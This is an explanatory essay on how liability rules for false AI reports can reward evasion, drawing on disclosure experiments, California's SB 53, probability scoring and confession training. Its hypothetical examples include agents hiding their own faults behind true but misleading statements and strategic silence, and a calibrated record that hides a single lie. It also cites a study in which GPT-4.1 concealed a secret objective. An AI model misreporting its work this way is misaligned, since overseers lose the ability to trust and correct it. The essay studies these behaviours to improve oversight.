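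The system's stated uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it hardly rose when similar pieces were on the board, even though the system then made many more mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues found that it often chose the wrong look-alike with nearly as much confidence as it had in the right piece. A developer who honestly tried to attach caveats only to doubtful reports could still miss these errors. Participants judged recordings instead of working with the system, so they had little chance to learn how far to trust its hedges.

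More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight medical questions and gave them an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the uncertain words. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the system more. Scoring each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because the scores made it seem already checked.

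Even an accurate warning has limited value to a reader who can't act on it. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and others (2020) that found confidence scores led people to rely more on the predictions that were more likely to be right. The participants' decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. An overseer who learns that an agent is only 60% sure of a cause needs the server log or someone else who can investigate.

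### Shorter reports, fewer alerts or better wording?

If a report is too long, its reader may never reach the sentence that matters. The agent could open each report with what has changed since the last one. In 10-Ks, the most useful information that investors missed seems to have been in such changes. If an overseer reads every alert but most are false alarms, the developer can make the alerts more selective or rank them. Suppose the system flags all 400 reports below 95% confidence. An overseer who picks 100 of these at random finds about 18 falsehoods. If the system keeps every flag but marks the 100 reports with the lowest confidence as urgent, an overseer who checks those finds 40.

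Neither remedy helps when the wording is uninformative. "This analysis may contain errors" is already short, and if the developer removed it from 900 of the thousand reports at random, the overseer would still find only about 8 falsehoods in 100 checks. The caveat has to depend on how likely the report is to be wrong, so the developer needs to record how often each phrase accompanies a mistake, as researchers have begun to do for radiologists.

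Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A specific caveat takes more words than a generic one, so a thousand specific caveats could overload an overseer who had learned to skip generic ones. More selective alerts are easier to take seriously, but the system will then fail to warn of some real faults.

A developer would have little reason to remove caveats under a rule that excuses falsehoods accompanied by one. Cutting 1,000 caveats to the 100 most useful would expose the developer to 36 more fines. Ranking all 1,000 instead would cost much less, because every report would keep its caveat. But ranking would be safe only if adjudicators did not treat a low ranking as a promise that the report was true.

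## Can an overseer treat vagueness and silence as bad news?

An overseer learns nothing from a caveat that appears on every report. Silence can be more informative if the system would have reported good news. Economists have developed this idea into the strongest reply to the worry that strict rules encourage evasion. If overseers assume the worst about whatever a report leaves out, a developer gains nothing from evasion, and a ban on false statements is enough to bring out the truth.

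### How silence unravels

Suppose an AI agent runs five security tests on a software update. The overseer can't see the results and thinks every score from 0 to 5 is equally likely. The developer wants the overseer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. A rule against false statements stops the agent from misreporting the score but lets it say nothing.

An overseer who drew no conclusion from silence would estimate the average score, 2.5. A developer whose update scored 5 therefore does better by having the agent report it. Once the overseer realises this, silence can only mean a score of 0 to 4, and the estimate falls to 2. Now a score of 4 is worth reporting too, and the same reasoning then applies to 3, 2 and 1 in turn.

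| Scores that silence could still mean | Overseer's estimate | Score that the developer now reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 to 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | – |

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. The argument also applies to vague reports. If the agent says "at least two tests passed", a sceptical overseer takes this to mean exactly two, because an agent with three passes would have said "at least three".

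The argument assumes that the overseer follows this reasoning, that the agent is certain to know what the score is, and that reporting it has no downside for the developer. None of these assumptions is safe for AI reports.

### Readers who take silence at face value

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studies the case where some readers are naive. A naive reader treats silence as if it came from an average sender and takes a range to mean its midpoint. A sender then does best to give a range from the true number up to the maximum. If a rule allows only exact numbers or silence, senders with low numbers say nothing.

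In the software example, suppose that half of all overseers are naive and the rest are fully sceptical.

| Tests passed | Report if ranges are allowed | Naive estimate | Sceptical estimate | Report if only exact scores are allowed | Naive estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | 1 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | 2 | "2" | 2 | 2 |
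| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | 3 | "3" | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | "4 or 5" | 4.5 | 4 | "4" | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 |

Sceptical overseers do slightly better when the agent can give ranges, because they can work out every score, but naive overseers do much worse. Averaged over both groups, the squared error is 1.15 with ranges and 0.75 with exact scores. Deversi and colleagues prove that exact scores give the lower average error in this game whatever the share of naive overseers.

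They then paid 158 people in Munich to play the game for 15 rounds, with randomly chosen partners. Senders earned more when readers guessed high, and readers earned more when they guessed accurately. After each round, both players learned the true number and the guess. Senders who could use ranges disclosed something 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who had to be exact. The most common ranges ran from the true number up to 5, as the theory predicts, except that senders with a 1 more often stayed silent. Under the exact rule, hardly anyone revealed a 0 or a 1, 40% revealed a 2, and more than 80% revealed higher numbers.

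The researchers counted readers as naive if at least 15% of their guesses after silence or a range were the exact midpoint, and 43% of readers qualified. The exact rule reduced naive readers' average mistake by about 0.25 and had no significant effect on the others. Across all readers, the reduction was only 0.06, which could be due to chance. It rose to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers kept only the 70% of cases in which the sender behaved as the theory predicts. They added this restriction after the fact, so the overall benefit is less certain than the benefit to naive readers.

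Much of the uncertainty came from 12 cases in which a sender with a 5 said nothing, 11 of them under the exact rule. The mistakes were large because 5 was the best possible number, and no sensible reader would infer that from silence. Such cases could be much more common with AI. In the training experiments on maths problems, most of the answers that the most heavily penalised model withheld were correct. If training makes an agent that reluctant to answer, it will often stay silent when the news is good, and a sceptical overseer will make the same large mistakes.

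*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found similar naivety in a larger experiment at Harvard, in which 324 people played 45 rounds. The secret number ran from 1 to 5, and senders had to reveal it exactly or say nothing. They revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was profitable, because readers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average after silence. Raising the stakes tenfold did not bring readers' guesses any closer to the most profitable ones. Many people shrewdly hid their own low numbers as senders but failed to suspect others of doing so as readers.

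An overseer may not notice a gap more easily when the rest of a report is informative. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave each sender two secret numbers instead of one, so a reader could see one number next to a blank where the other should have been. Senders expected this to make readers suspicious, and they revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5% with a single number. But readers became no more suspicious, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to the overall average of 3.

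If overseers read the same way, many would not suspect a problem when an agent reports that the login and payment tests passed but doesn't mention the other eighteen. The senders' behaviour is more encouraging, since a developer may disclose more simply because it expects scepticism. That would probably last only until the developer learned how trusting its overseers were.

### Vague messages in place of lies

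Nobody could lie in these games, but *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) allowed lies and tested whether people would use vague messages instead. A leader and a follower each decided whether to contribute to a joint project, but only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the high value, each player gained by contributing. At the intermediate value, both did better if they both contributed than if neither did, but each did best if only the other contributed. A leader who knew the value was intermediate therefore had a reason to conceal it.

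Thirty-two people played a version in which the leader had to name a single value. Another thirty-two played a version in which the leader could also name several values or leave the message blank. When the value was intermediate, leaders who had to be exact lied 72% of the time. Leaders who could be vague named a single false value 32% of the time and sent a vague or blank message 40% of the time.

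When the value was high, leaders said so plainly 78% of the time, so followers should have been suspicious of those vague messages. The table shows how often followers contributed after the leader did.

| Leader's message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 84% | 87% |
| "Intermediate" | 33% | 74% |
| "Intermediate or high" | – | 71% |
| Blank | – | 79% |

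In the second version, followers mostly copied the leader's actions and paid little attention to the message. The journal version, *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), likewise concludes that followers did not seem to realise what vague messages were hiding. The 74% figure is the most worrying for an overseer, because these followers ignored even a leader's open admission that the value was only intermediate. An overseer used to vague reports might similarly miss a frank one.

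This evidence is limited because each version had only four separate groups of players, and the differences between messages in the last column could be due to chance. Evasion also did little harm in this game. At the intermediate value, a follower who matched the leader's contribution earned 90 points instead of 100 for holding back, and both players still did much better than if neither had contributed. After a blank message, which sometimes concealed a high value, followers who contributed roughly broke even on average. By contrast, an overseer who wrongly approves a faulty update does not share the developer's gain.

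In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) compared several kinds of evasion with outright lies in three online experiments with 3,615 people. A spin of a wheel picked one of 11 red and 9 blue segments. Six segments were hidden, so the sender did not always know the colour. The sender earned £2 if the reader guessed red and £1 if the reader guessed blue, while the reader earned £2 only for a correct guess. A sender who saw a blue segment could either tell the truth or choose a single alternative, which varied between groups.

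The table compares each alternative with the direct lie "The segment is RED". The figures are differences in percentage points, adjusted for participants' beliefs and backgrounds.

| Alternative to the truth | Senders who chose it | Senders who chose it when the reader would later learn what they knew | Readers who then guessed red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know the colour of the segment" | +3.6 (could be chance) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −23.0 |
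| "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE" | +13.0 | +10.8 | −12.5 |
| Silence | +12.5 | +1.7 (could be chance) | −25.3 |

Senders were more willing to use a partial truth or silence than a lie, even though they expected silence to work less well. A fine for false statements would presumably strengthen that preference, although a developer would be avoiding the fine rather than guilt.

Alempaki and colleagues conclude that readers were naive and took messages at face value. The wheel explains part of the pattern, though. If half of the senders who saw blue deceived, "The segment is RED" would be true six times out of ten, while the segment would be red only five times out of ten after any of the evasive messages. A careful reader would therefore also trust the direct claim more. But the odds were identical for all three evasions at any given rate of deception, so the wording must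 largely explain why readers found the partial truth significantly more convincing than silence or claimed ignorance.

The partial truth was accurate about the wheel as a whole, but the sender knew something much more specific. In the database incident, an agent could likewise write that "most overnight deletions come from scheduled backup jobs", even if its command history showed that its own clean-up script was responsible. No sentence in the report would be false, and the overseer would probably trust the agent more than one that said nothing.

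Deception fell by 8.5 percentage points overall when senders knew that the reader would find out whether they had seen the colour, and deceptive silence fell from 54% to 45%. The researchers ran the experiments with and without this disclosure seven weeks apart, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a developer would use silence less if overseers could later inspect what the agent had known. Partial truths would be harder to discourage this way, since senders used them almost as often when they expected exposure.

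### When the system really does not know

Unravelling can also fail when every reader is perfectly rational. As Farina and Leccese note, Dye in 1985 and Jung and Kwon in 1988 showed that full disclosure breaks down if readers are unsure whether the sender has any information. A sender with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the test server crashed, so the agent never got the results. The overseer can't tell a crash from a refusal to answer. If only developers with a score of 0 kept quiet, a rational overseer would estimate 1.8 after silence, because most silences would come from crashes and the average update scores 2.5. But then a developer with a score of 1 also does better by keeping quiet, which lowers the estimate to about 1.6. Because that is below 2, a developer with a score of 2 reports it, and no one else switches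 to silence.

| Chance that the agent doesn't know | Scores that the developer hides | Best estimate after silence | Silences that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None above 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.6 | 24% |
| 30% | 0 and 1 | 1.6 | 56% |
| 60% | 0, 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 75% |

As ignorance becomes more common, the developer hides more, but the overseer has less reason to think badly of any particular silence. An overseer who assumed a score of 0 in the third row would underestimate these updates by 1.6 on average and wrongly suspect the agent in more than half the cases. According to Farina and Leccese, two laboratory studies allowed for uninformed senders, one by Dickhaut and others and one by King and Wallin, and the results of both broadly matched the theory.

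Treating every "I don't know" as a failure also penalizes abstention, which encourages guessing. If the law punishes false guesses as well, an agent that has honestly failed to find the answer has no safe response.

If an overseer accepts ignorance as an excuse, a developer can arrange for the agent not to know. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers may avoid testing their products in case customers later ask for the results. A developer could similarly leave an awkward test out of the agent's instructions. The overseer can partly get around this by first asking whether the agent ran the test, and then asking for the result. The overseer can usually check the first answer in a log. If the agent did run the test, silence about the result is suspicious. If it didn't, the overseer can ask why not, or order the test.

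### Fines make definite answers costly

A strict rule makes unravelling more likely by deterring lies, but it also makes it less likely because the developer takes a legal risk with every definite statement, even an honest one. Economists have long known that full disclosure can break down when disclosure is costly, and fines for honest mistakes make it costly.

In the software example, suppose that the agent always knows the score as well as its evidence allows, but each definite report costs the developer the equivalent of 1.25 points in expected fines. Developers with scores of 5, 4 and 3 still gain by reporting. Silence would then mean a score of 0 to 2, which the overseer would estimate as 1. A developer with a score of 2 would keep quiet, because reporting would leave it with only 0.75 after the expected fine. If the expected fine were worth 3 points, even a developer with a perfect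 score would keep quiet, because it would get 2 for reporting and 2.5 for saying nothing. The overseer would then have no reason to treat silence as bad news.

An agent under a strict rule risks almost nothing by copying a test result from a log, since there is little chance of a mistake. It risks much more by stating what caused an unfamiliar failure. A strict rule is therefore most likely to suppress judgements like these, and an overseer's scepticism about vagueness and silence is least effective at drawing them out.

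The developer must also lose something when the overseer thinks badly of its system. In the experiments, a reader's low guess automatically reduced the sender's pay. An overseer who can block a release or cancel a contract has similar leverage. But some public bodies that evaluate AI systems have no enforcement powers, so a developer may not care if they assume the worst.

### Which silences should an overseer distrust?

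How suspicious an overseer can reasonably be of a gap in an agent's reports depends mainly on whether the agent had the missing information.

| Overseer's question | What the agent is likely to know | Reasonable reading of silence or vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the payment tests pass?" | The result, if the log shows that the tests ran | They failed |
| "Did your script delete any records last night?" | The answer, if the agent keeps a full command history | It did |
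| "What caused the outage?" | Perhaps only a probability | Weak evidence that the agent or its developer was at fault |
| "Why did you choose this method?" | Possibly very little about its own reasoning | Almost no evidence either way |

Vagueness can also be sincere. Suppose an agent estimates that 3,000 records disappeared, but its evidence is consistent with anything from 2,500 to 3,500. If the agent reports that range, an overseer who always assumes the worst will take it to mean 3,500. The developer can make the loss look smaller by training the agent to report a narrower range than the evidence supports, such as 2,900 to 3,100. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that if an organisation is vague because it is unsure, forcing it to be precise would make its readers too confident.

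In the earlier version of the incident, the agent was 80% sure that its script had deleted the records. If it says only "either my script or the backup job", it is being vague, because it could have given the probability. But a sceptical overseer who took that answer as a confession would be wrong one time in five. If the agent does give the 80% figure, the overseer should check how often the agent's 80% claims prove true. An overseer who treats stated uncertainty as an admission of guilt gives the developer a reason to stop the agent from stating its uncertainty.

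Scepticism also requires the overseer to know what the developer would like them to believe. This is obvious for a safety test, but not always for a capability test. A developer may want customers to think its system is highly skilled at finding security flaws, and a regulator to think it is not. If the agent won't answer a question about this skill, an overseer who doesn't know which audience the developer had in mind can't tell whether the system's skill is high or low. Deversi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet in which readers did better when senders' incentives to pass for another type did not form a cycle, such as A wanting to pass for B, B for C, and C for A.

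### Learning to be suspicious

Readers in these experiments improved with practice only when they got the right kind of feedback. In one version of the Harvard experiment, Jin and colleagues told players after every round what the secret number had been and whether the sender had revealed it. Over all 45 rounds, these readers guessed 1.9 on average after silence, while those who got no feedback guessed about 2.25. By the last 15 rounds, the readers with feedback had almost stopped overestimating hidden numbers, and play had settled close to full unravelling.

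General statistics did not have the same effect. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders in their session had revealed each number. These players could have worked out from this what silence meant, but their next guesses were no lower. A dashboard that shows how often an agent abstains on each subject might be just as ineffective. An overseer would probably learn more by regularly picking a few silent or vague reports at random, finding out the truth within a day or two, and comparing it with what they had assumed. The same checks would show how many silences were honest, which an overseer needs to know to decide how suspicious to be.

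In the Munich experiment, where everyone got feedback, senders also adapted. Under the exact rule, the share who revealed a 2 rose from 21% in the first five rounds to 67% in the last five, probably because readers had become harder to fool. When ranges were allowed, readers at first guessed about a third of the way up the possible range, and by the end about a fifth of the way up. They still overestimated, but a developer facing such readers would gain less from a vague report.

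Jin and colleagues point out that buyers learn some things about a product much faster than others. They find out at once whether a cereal is crunchy, but may never learn how much fat is in a salad dressing, and makers of fatty dressings did not volunteer that information. Similarly, an overseer of an AI agent would soon discover that a backup had failed, but might never learn why a model had behaved strangely in one conversation, and so would get little practice in interpreting its silence about such things. Developers also replace their models often, and a new version may stay silent for different reasons from the old one.

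## Which rules punish deception without rewarding evasion?

An overseer's suspicion leads an agent to tell the truth only if the developer is worse off when the agent stays silent and someone can later find out what the agent knew. Lawmakers can write rules that help meet both conditions, and several designs come closer than a strict rule to punishing deception without rewarding evasion. But none of them punishes every false statement, so people who favour strictness can object to each.

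### Punishing carelessness instead of error

Under the standard in *Truthful AI*, a developer is responsible only for negligent falsehoods. Evans and colleagues suggest judging negligence in two steps. Evaluators first decide whether a statement was too likely to be false, using everything now known, including facts that emerged later. They then judge whether an AI system could have recognised this at the time, which they might do by testing other systems in the same position. Suppose a sales system claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have said something more truthful or admitted that they didn't know. The sales system's own capability makes no difference, because otherwise a company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a weak system.

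In the database incident, the agent thought its own script was 80% likely to be the cause. If the backup job turned out to be responsible, the developer would have a good defence, since other agents with the same logs would have said much the same. Evans and colleagues also want sanctions to rise sharply with severity, so that a claim any informed person would call plainly false is punished far more heavily than a slight inaccuracy. A system can make a falsehood less severe by noting its uncertainty. This is fair to honest systems, but it also protects systems that hedge defensively, and it leaves silence unpunished.

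California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a fault-based rule for what developers themselves say. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer can still be penalized for a sincere but careless statement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exemption late and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation for large developers. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) shows that the amount depends on severity and that only the state's Attorney General can sue.

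The exemption may not be enough to keep developers from avoiding the subject of risk. In the comments on the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that saying nothing about catastrophic risk was probably still safer than relying on good faith. Another replied that the law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The first reader pointed out that this requirement doesn't cover podcasts and blog posts.

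Lawyers already recommend vagueness where the law allows it. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) advises AI companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. It cites an investors' lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. The court let the investors challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, but not the claim that they were "fully driverless". Although securities fraud requires fault, the more precise claim still carried more legal risk.

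Defenders of a strict rule can reply that judging good faith and reasonableness brings back the inquiry they wanted to avoid. Comparing a statement with what other systems would say avoids the question of sincerity, but Evans and colleagues admit that this comparison fails if every system in a field has the same incentive to mislead. Evaluators would then have to build their own honest system for comparison, which could be expensive.

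### A duty to answer set questions

A regulator can discourage silence by listing questions that developers must answer in a report. SB 53 does this for critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists what the notification must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer can hardly be vague about the date or the internal use, but has more room to be vague in the short statement.

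An overseer could put similar questions to an agent. After the database incident, they might be:

- Which of your processes were able to delete customer records last night, and which of them ran?
- How many records are missing? Give a range that you are 90% sure contains the number.
- What is the most likely cause, and how likely is it?
- What evidence would settle the matter?

Under this design, "some records became unavailable" fails because it doesn't answer the second question, and "many factors affect data integrity" fails because it doesn't answer the third. A refusal without a reason also fails. The agent may still answer "unknown" if it explains why, for example because the backup job's log is missing, and the overseer can check that explanation.

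The exception for explained ignorance is essential, because a penalty on every refusal would push an agent that honestly doesn't know into guessing.

Set questions are also useful because they leave a record. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and didn't disclose that it had then dragged her about 20 feet. As Pao and colleagues describe the case, state and federal reporting rules required Cruise to describe what had happened, and the court later compared its public statements with the regulatory record. But the full account reached the public only after California had suspended the company's permit, so the reporting duty helped more with proving the omission than with preventing it.

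Follow-up questions can expose reports that are true but misleading. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system "Is that everything you know about the topic?", or whether an independent auditor would judge that it had been misleading. The agent that mentioned only the login and payment tests would then have to disclose the eighteen failures, lie, or refuse to answer. If most systems answer such questions routinely, a refusal becomes suspicious. Players in laboratory experiments who had to be exact misled naive readers less, which gives some support to requiring answers in a fixed form.

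A developer could still prepare for the questions it expects by training the agent to answer them literally and volunteer nothing else, or by keeping it from running tests that might produce awkward results. The overseer would therefore need to vary the questions and require the developer to keep complete logs.

A defender of strictness could object that someone now has to decide how vague is too vague, which is no easier than deciding whether a statement was honest. That is partly true, but an adjudicator can check whether a box contains a number without knowing what the agent believes. The defender could also accept the duty to answer and keep strict liability for false answers. The agent could then no longer evade questions, but its developer would be liable whenever a well-supported answer turned out to be wrong.

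### Scoring probabilities over many reports

An overseer can avoid punishing well-supported mistakes by asking for a probability and judging the whole record. The Brier score, the same squared gap that measured the overseer's accuracy in the database incident, can serve as the charge for each report. If a claim has a true probability p of being right and the agent states q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

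The agent can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the matter is given its evidence. The second term is the added loss from stating any number other than p, so the agent does best by stating exactly what it believes. If it does, its expected loss is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.24 at 60%. If the overseer scores silence as though the agent had said 50%, the loss for silence is always 0.25, and an accurate report never does worse on average.

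| True chance that the claim is right | Expected loss if the agent states it accurately | If it says 50% or nothing | If it bluffs with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Defensive hedging now increases an agent's expected loss too. An agent that is 80% sure its script deleted the records but says 55% has an expected loss of 0.22, compared with 0.16 if it says 80%.

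One false report can't be a breach under this system, because even a well-calibrated agent will sometimes be wrong. An agent that states 90% confidence in a claim loses 0.81 if the claim is false, which should happen about once in ten such claims. Among 300 of them, an honest agent will usually get between 20 and 40 wrong. If 60 are wrong, the overseer has good evidence that the agent overstates its confidence. Ten claims would provide much weaker evidence, since an honest agent would get three or more of them wrong about 7% of the time.

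The Brier score also penalizes a system for hiding which reports it is less sure of. A test of calibration alone would miss this. In the example of a thousand reports, 92.4% are true. A system that labeled every one "92.4% likely" would be perfectly calibrated, but an overseer couldn't tell which reports to check. Its average loss would be 0.070, compared with 0.057 if it stated its real confidence in each.

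When agents answer with probabilities, overseers can also penalise refusal more heavily without encouraging guesswork. An agent that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can say 50% and take a penalty of 0.25, so it would have no reason to bluff even if the penalty for refusing were 0.5. This solves a problem with the duty to answer, under which an agent that doesn't know the answer has to persuade someone that it really doesn't know.

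Reporting is guaranteed to do no worse than silence only if the agent's stated confidence is accurate. If its 90% claims are true only 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of an overconfident system, reporting them brings an average penalty of 0.25, the same as silence. Reporting a weak suspicion also lowers the penalty very little, by only 0.01 for a claim that is 60% likely. That won't be enough to make the agent mention something that would embarrass the developer. Scoring also requires the overseer to learn what really happened for at least a random sample of the reports.

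### Rare events and selective lies

Scoring works worst for the events that overseers most want to hear about. Suppose that on twenty occasions an agent reports a 1% chance that someone is stealing a model's weights, when the evidence supports 5%. Even at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty is a theft, and the agent's record would then look excellent. Understating the risk adds only 0.0016 to its expected loss each time. The score also doesn't depend on how much harm an error does, so a missed theft counts no more than a wrong timestamp.

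Defenders of a strict rule can reasonably object that a good record can hide one carefully chosen lie. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but they compare it to a person who is scrupulously accurate until one lie is important enough to tell.

The Brier score would expose that system in a small test, because an honest system would have lost almost nothing on such easy questions. But a single lie is hard to detect in a long record. If a system gave accurate probabilities in 1,000 reports like those in the earlier example, and then said it was 99% sure of something it knew to be false, the lie would raise its average loss by about 0.001. Chance alone typically changes that average by about five times as much.

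So an overseer also needs a way to punish individual lies. Evans and colleagues would still treat a clearly false probability as negligent, even if the system was well calibrated overall. An agent would be in breach if it reported even once that it was 99% sure the payment tests had passed when its own log recorded a failure.

### A maximum error rate with minimum coverage

Some reports can't easily be expressed as probabilities, and some readers want a plain answer. In those cases, a regulator could set a maximum rate of false answers and require the AI to answer a minimum share of questions, so that it can't comply by answering almost none.

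Suppose the rule allows up to 5% of definite answers to be false and requires answers to at least 85% of questions. If the system with a thousand reports to make answered them all, 7.6% of its answers would be false, which is over the limit. If it withheld the 100 it was least sure of, 4% would be false and its coverage would be 90%, so it would comply. If it made only the 600 reports it was 99% sure of, its error rate would fall to 1%, but its coverage would be only 60%, which breaks the rule.

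The developer may leave 150 questions unanswered but needs only 100 of those for the weakest claims, so it could use the other 50 to hide whatever would embarrass it most. An overseer could make this harder by setting a minimum number of answers for each subject, so that a system couldn't answer every question about backups and none about its mistakes.

The system could also lower its error rate by padding its answers with obvious truths. Adding a thousand statements such as "the server has a clock" would cut the rate from 7.6% to 3.8% without correcting any errors. Evans and colleagues warn about this and suggest combining several measures. A simpler remedy is for the overseer to choose the questions. The overseer would also have to reject vague answers; otherwise, "some records became unavailable" would count towards coverage.

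An ordinary error rate also treats a slight inaccuracy and a flagrant lie alike. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and charging it

(1 − accuracy)^a

With a = 1, ten claims that are 90% accurate receive the same total penalty as one complete falsehood, while with a = 3 it would take a thousand. The steeper scale makes it harder for an evaluator to overlook a serious lie among small errors.

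The rate is hard to measure. If an overseer checks 100 answers from a system whose real error rate is 4%, more than five will be false about one time in five. The developer then fails by bad luck, and it may train the system to say less to leave a margin. Larger samples help, but very low limits require many tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is false, an overseer would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. The test questions must also resemble those the system gets in real use.

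Defenders of strict rules can point out that a 5% threshold permits 45 falsehoods in 900 answers, and that all 45 could be deliberate. They can also say that thresholds invite disputes. A February 2026 case reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) supports them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and OpenAI's called for special safeguards when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model in that category, without those safeguards.

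OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. So the two sides disagreed about both what the threshold was and whether the model had reached it. A rule with an exact percentage would avoid some of the dispute about the threshold, but people could still disagree about whether a model had reached it, because they could argue over which answers were false.

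A strict rule also leads to disputes, because an adjudicator has to decide for each report, rather than once for the whole record, whether "about 80% likely" was false or whether the report distorted a reader's belief.

### Protecting prompt corrections

A developer under a strict rule has a reason to hide mistakes it could still correct. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed, then finds one that failed. The fine for a false report is 20, and the overseer has a one-in-five chance of discovering the error on its own. Saying nothing costs the developer 4 on average, while a correction costs the full 20 because it proves the breach.

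A reduced fine can reverse this. If a prompt correction lowers the fine to 3, the developer does better by correcting the report but still has a reason to check it beforehand. Full immunity would remove that reason. The reduced fine has to be lower when discovery is less likely. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, staying silent costs the developer only 1 on average, so the fine for a corrected report has to be below 1.

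Aviation has used this kind of protection for decades. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others since 1976, separately from the regulator that can punish them. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that required aviation staff to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before.

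The rise is striking, but Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the protection together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer, and many may have concerned trivial incidents. Pilots, unlike AI developers, have a personal interest in preventing crashes. Still, the increase would be hard to explain unless fear of punishment had been suppressing reports.

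### Teaching a model to confess

AI developers can build a similar separation into training. In December 2025, OpenAI published an experiment on what it calls confessions. After answering, a model writes a report that lists the instructions it was given and says whether it followed them. OpenAI rewards this report only for honesty, and a confession never lowers the reward for the original answer, so the model gains nothing by concealing a shortcut. OpenAI reported that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

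Independent researchers got similar results with a simpler method. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used 385 school-level questions, each with both a right and a wrong answer, to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to report honestly whether the answer it had just given was true. They then gave the model tasks with a secret second objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. When arranging travel, for example, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even when they were far more expensive.

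When the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model almost always admitted it, and when there was nothing to confess, it confessed at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting with a multiple-choice question. The model denied or refused more often when they asked only open questions. This supports giving agents set questions with a limited choice of answers.

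Another of their experiments suggests that a strict rule could make confessions rarer. They chose difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, which suggests that it believed its answers. When they trained it to call those answers false, most of the improvement in confessing hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to call them true, as it seemed to believe, much of the improvement returned. Punishing sincere mistakes in training, as a strict rule encourages, may therefore make a model less likely to admit deliberate falsehoods. This result comes from a single model, so it is only a reason for concern.

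Confession also has limits as a safeguard. The trained model pursued its hidden objectives as often as before. When a user contradicted its operator's instructions, it followed the operator's instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%, which may partly explain why it ignored orders to keep a secret. The secrets were also written into its instructions, and a model that had picked up a bad objective during training instead might be unable to describe it.

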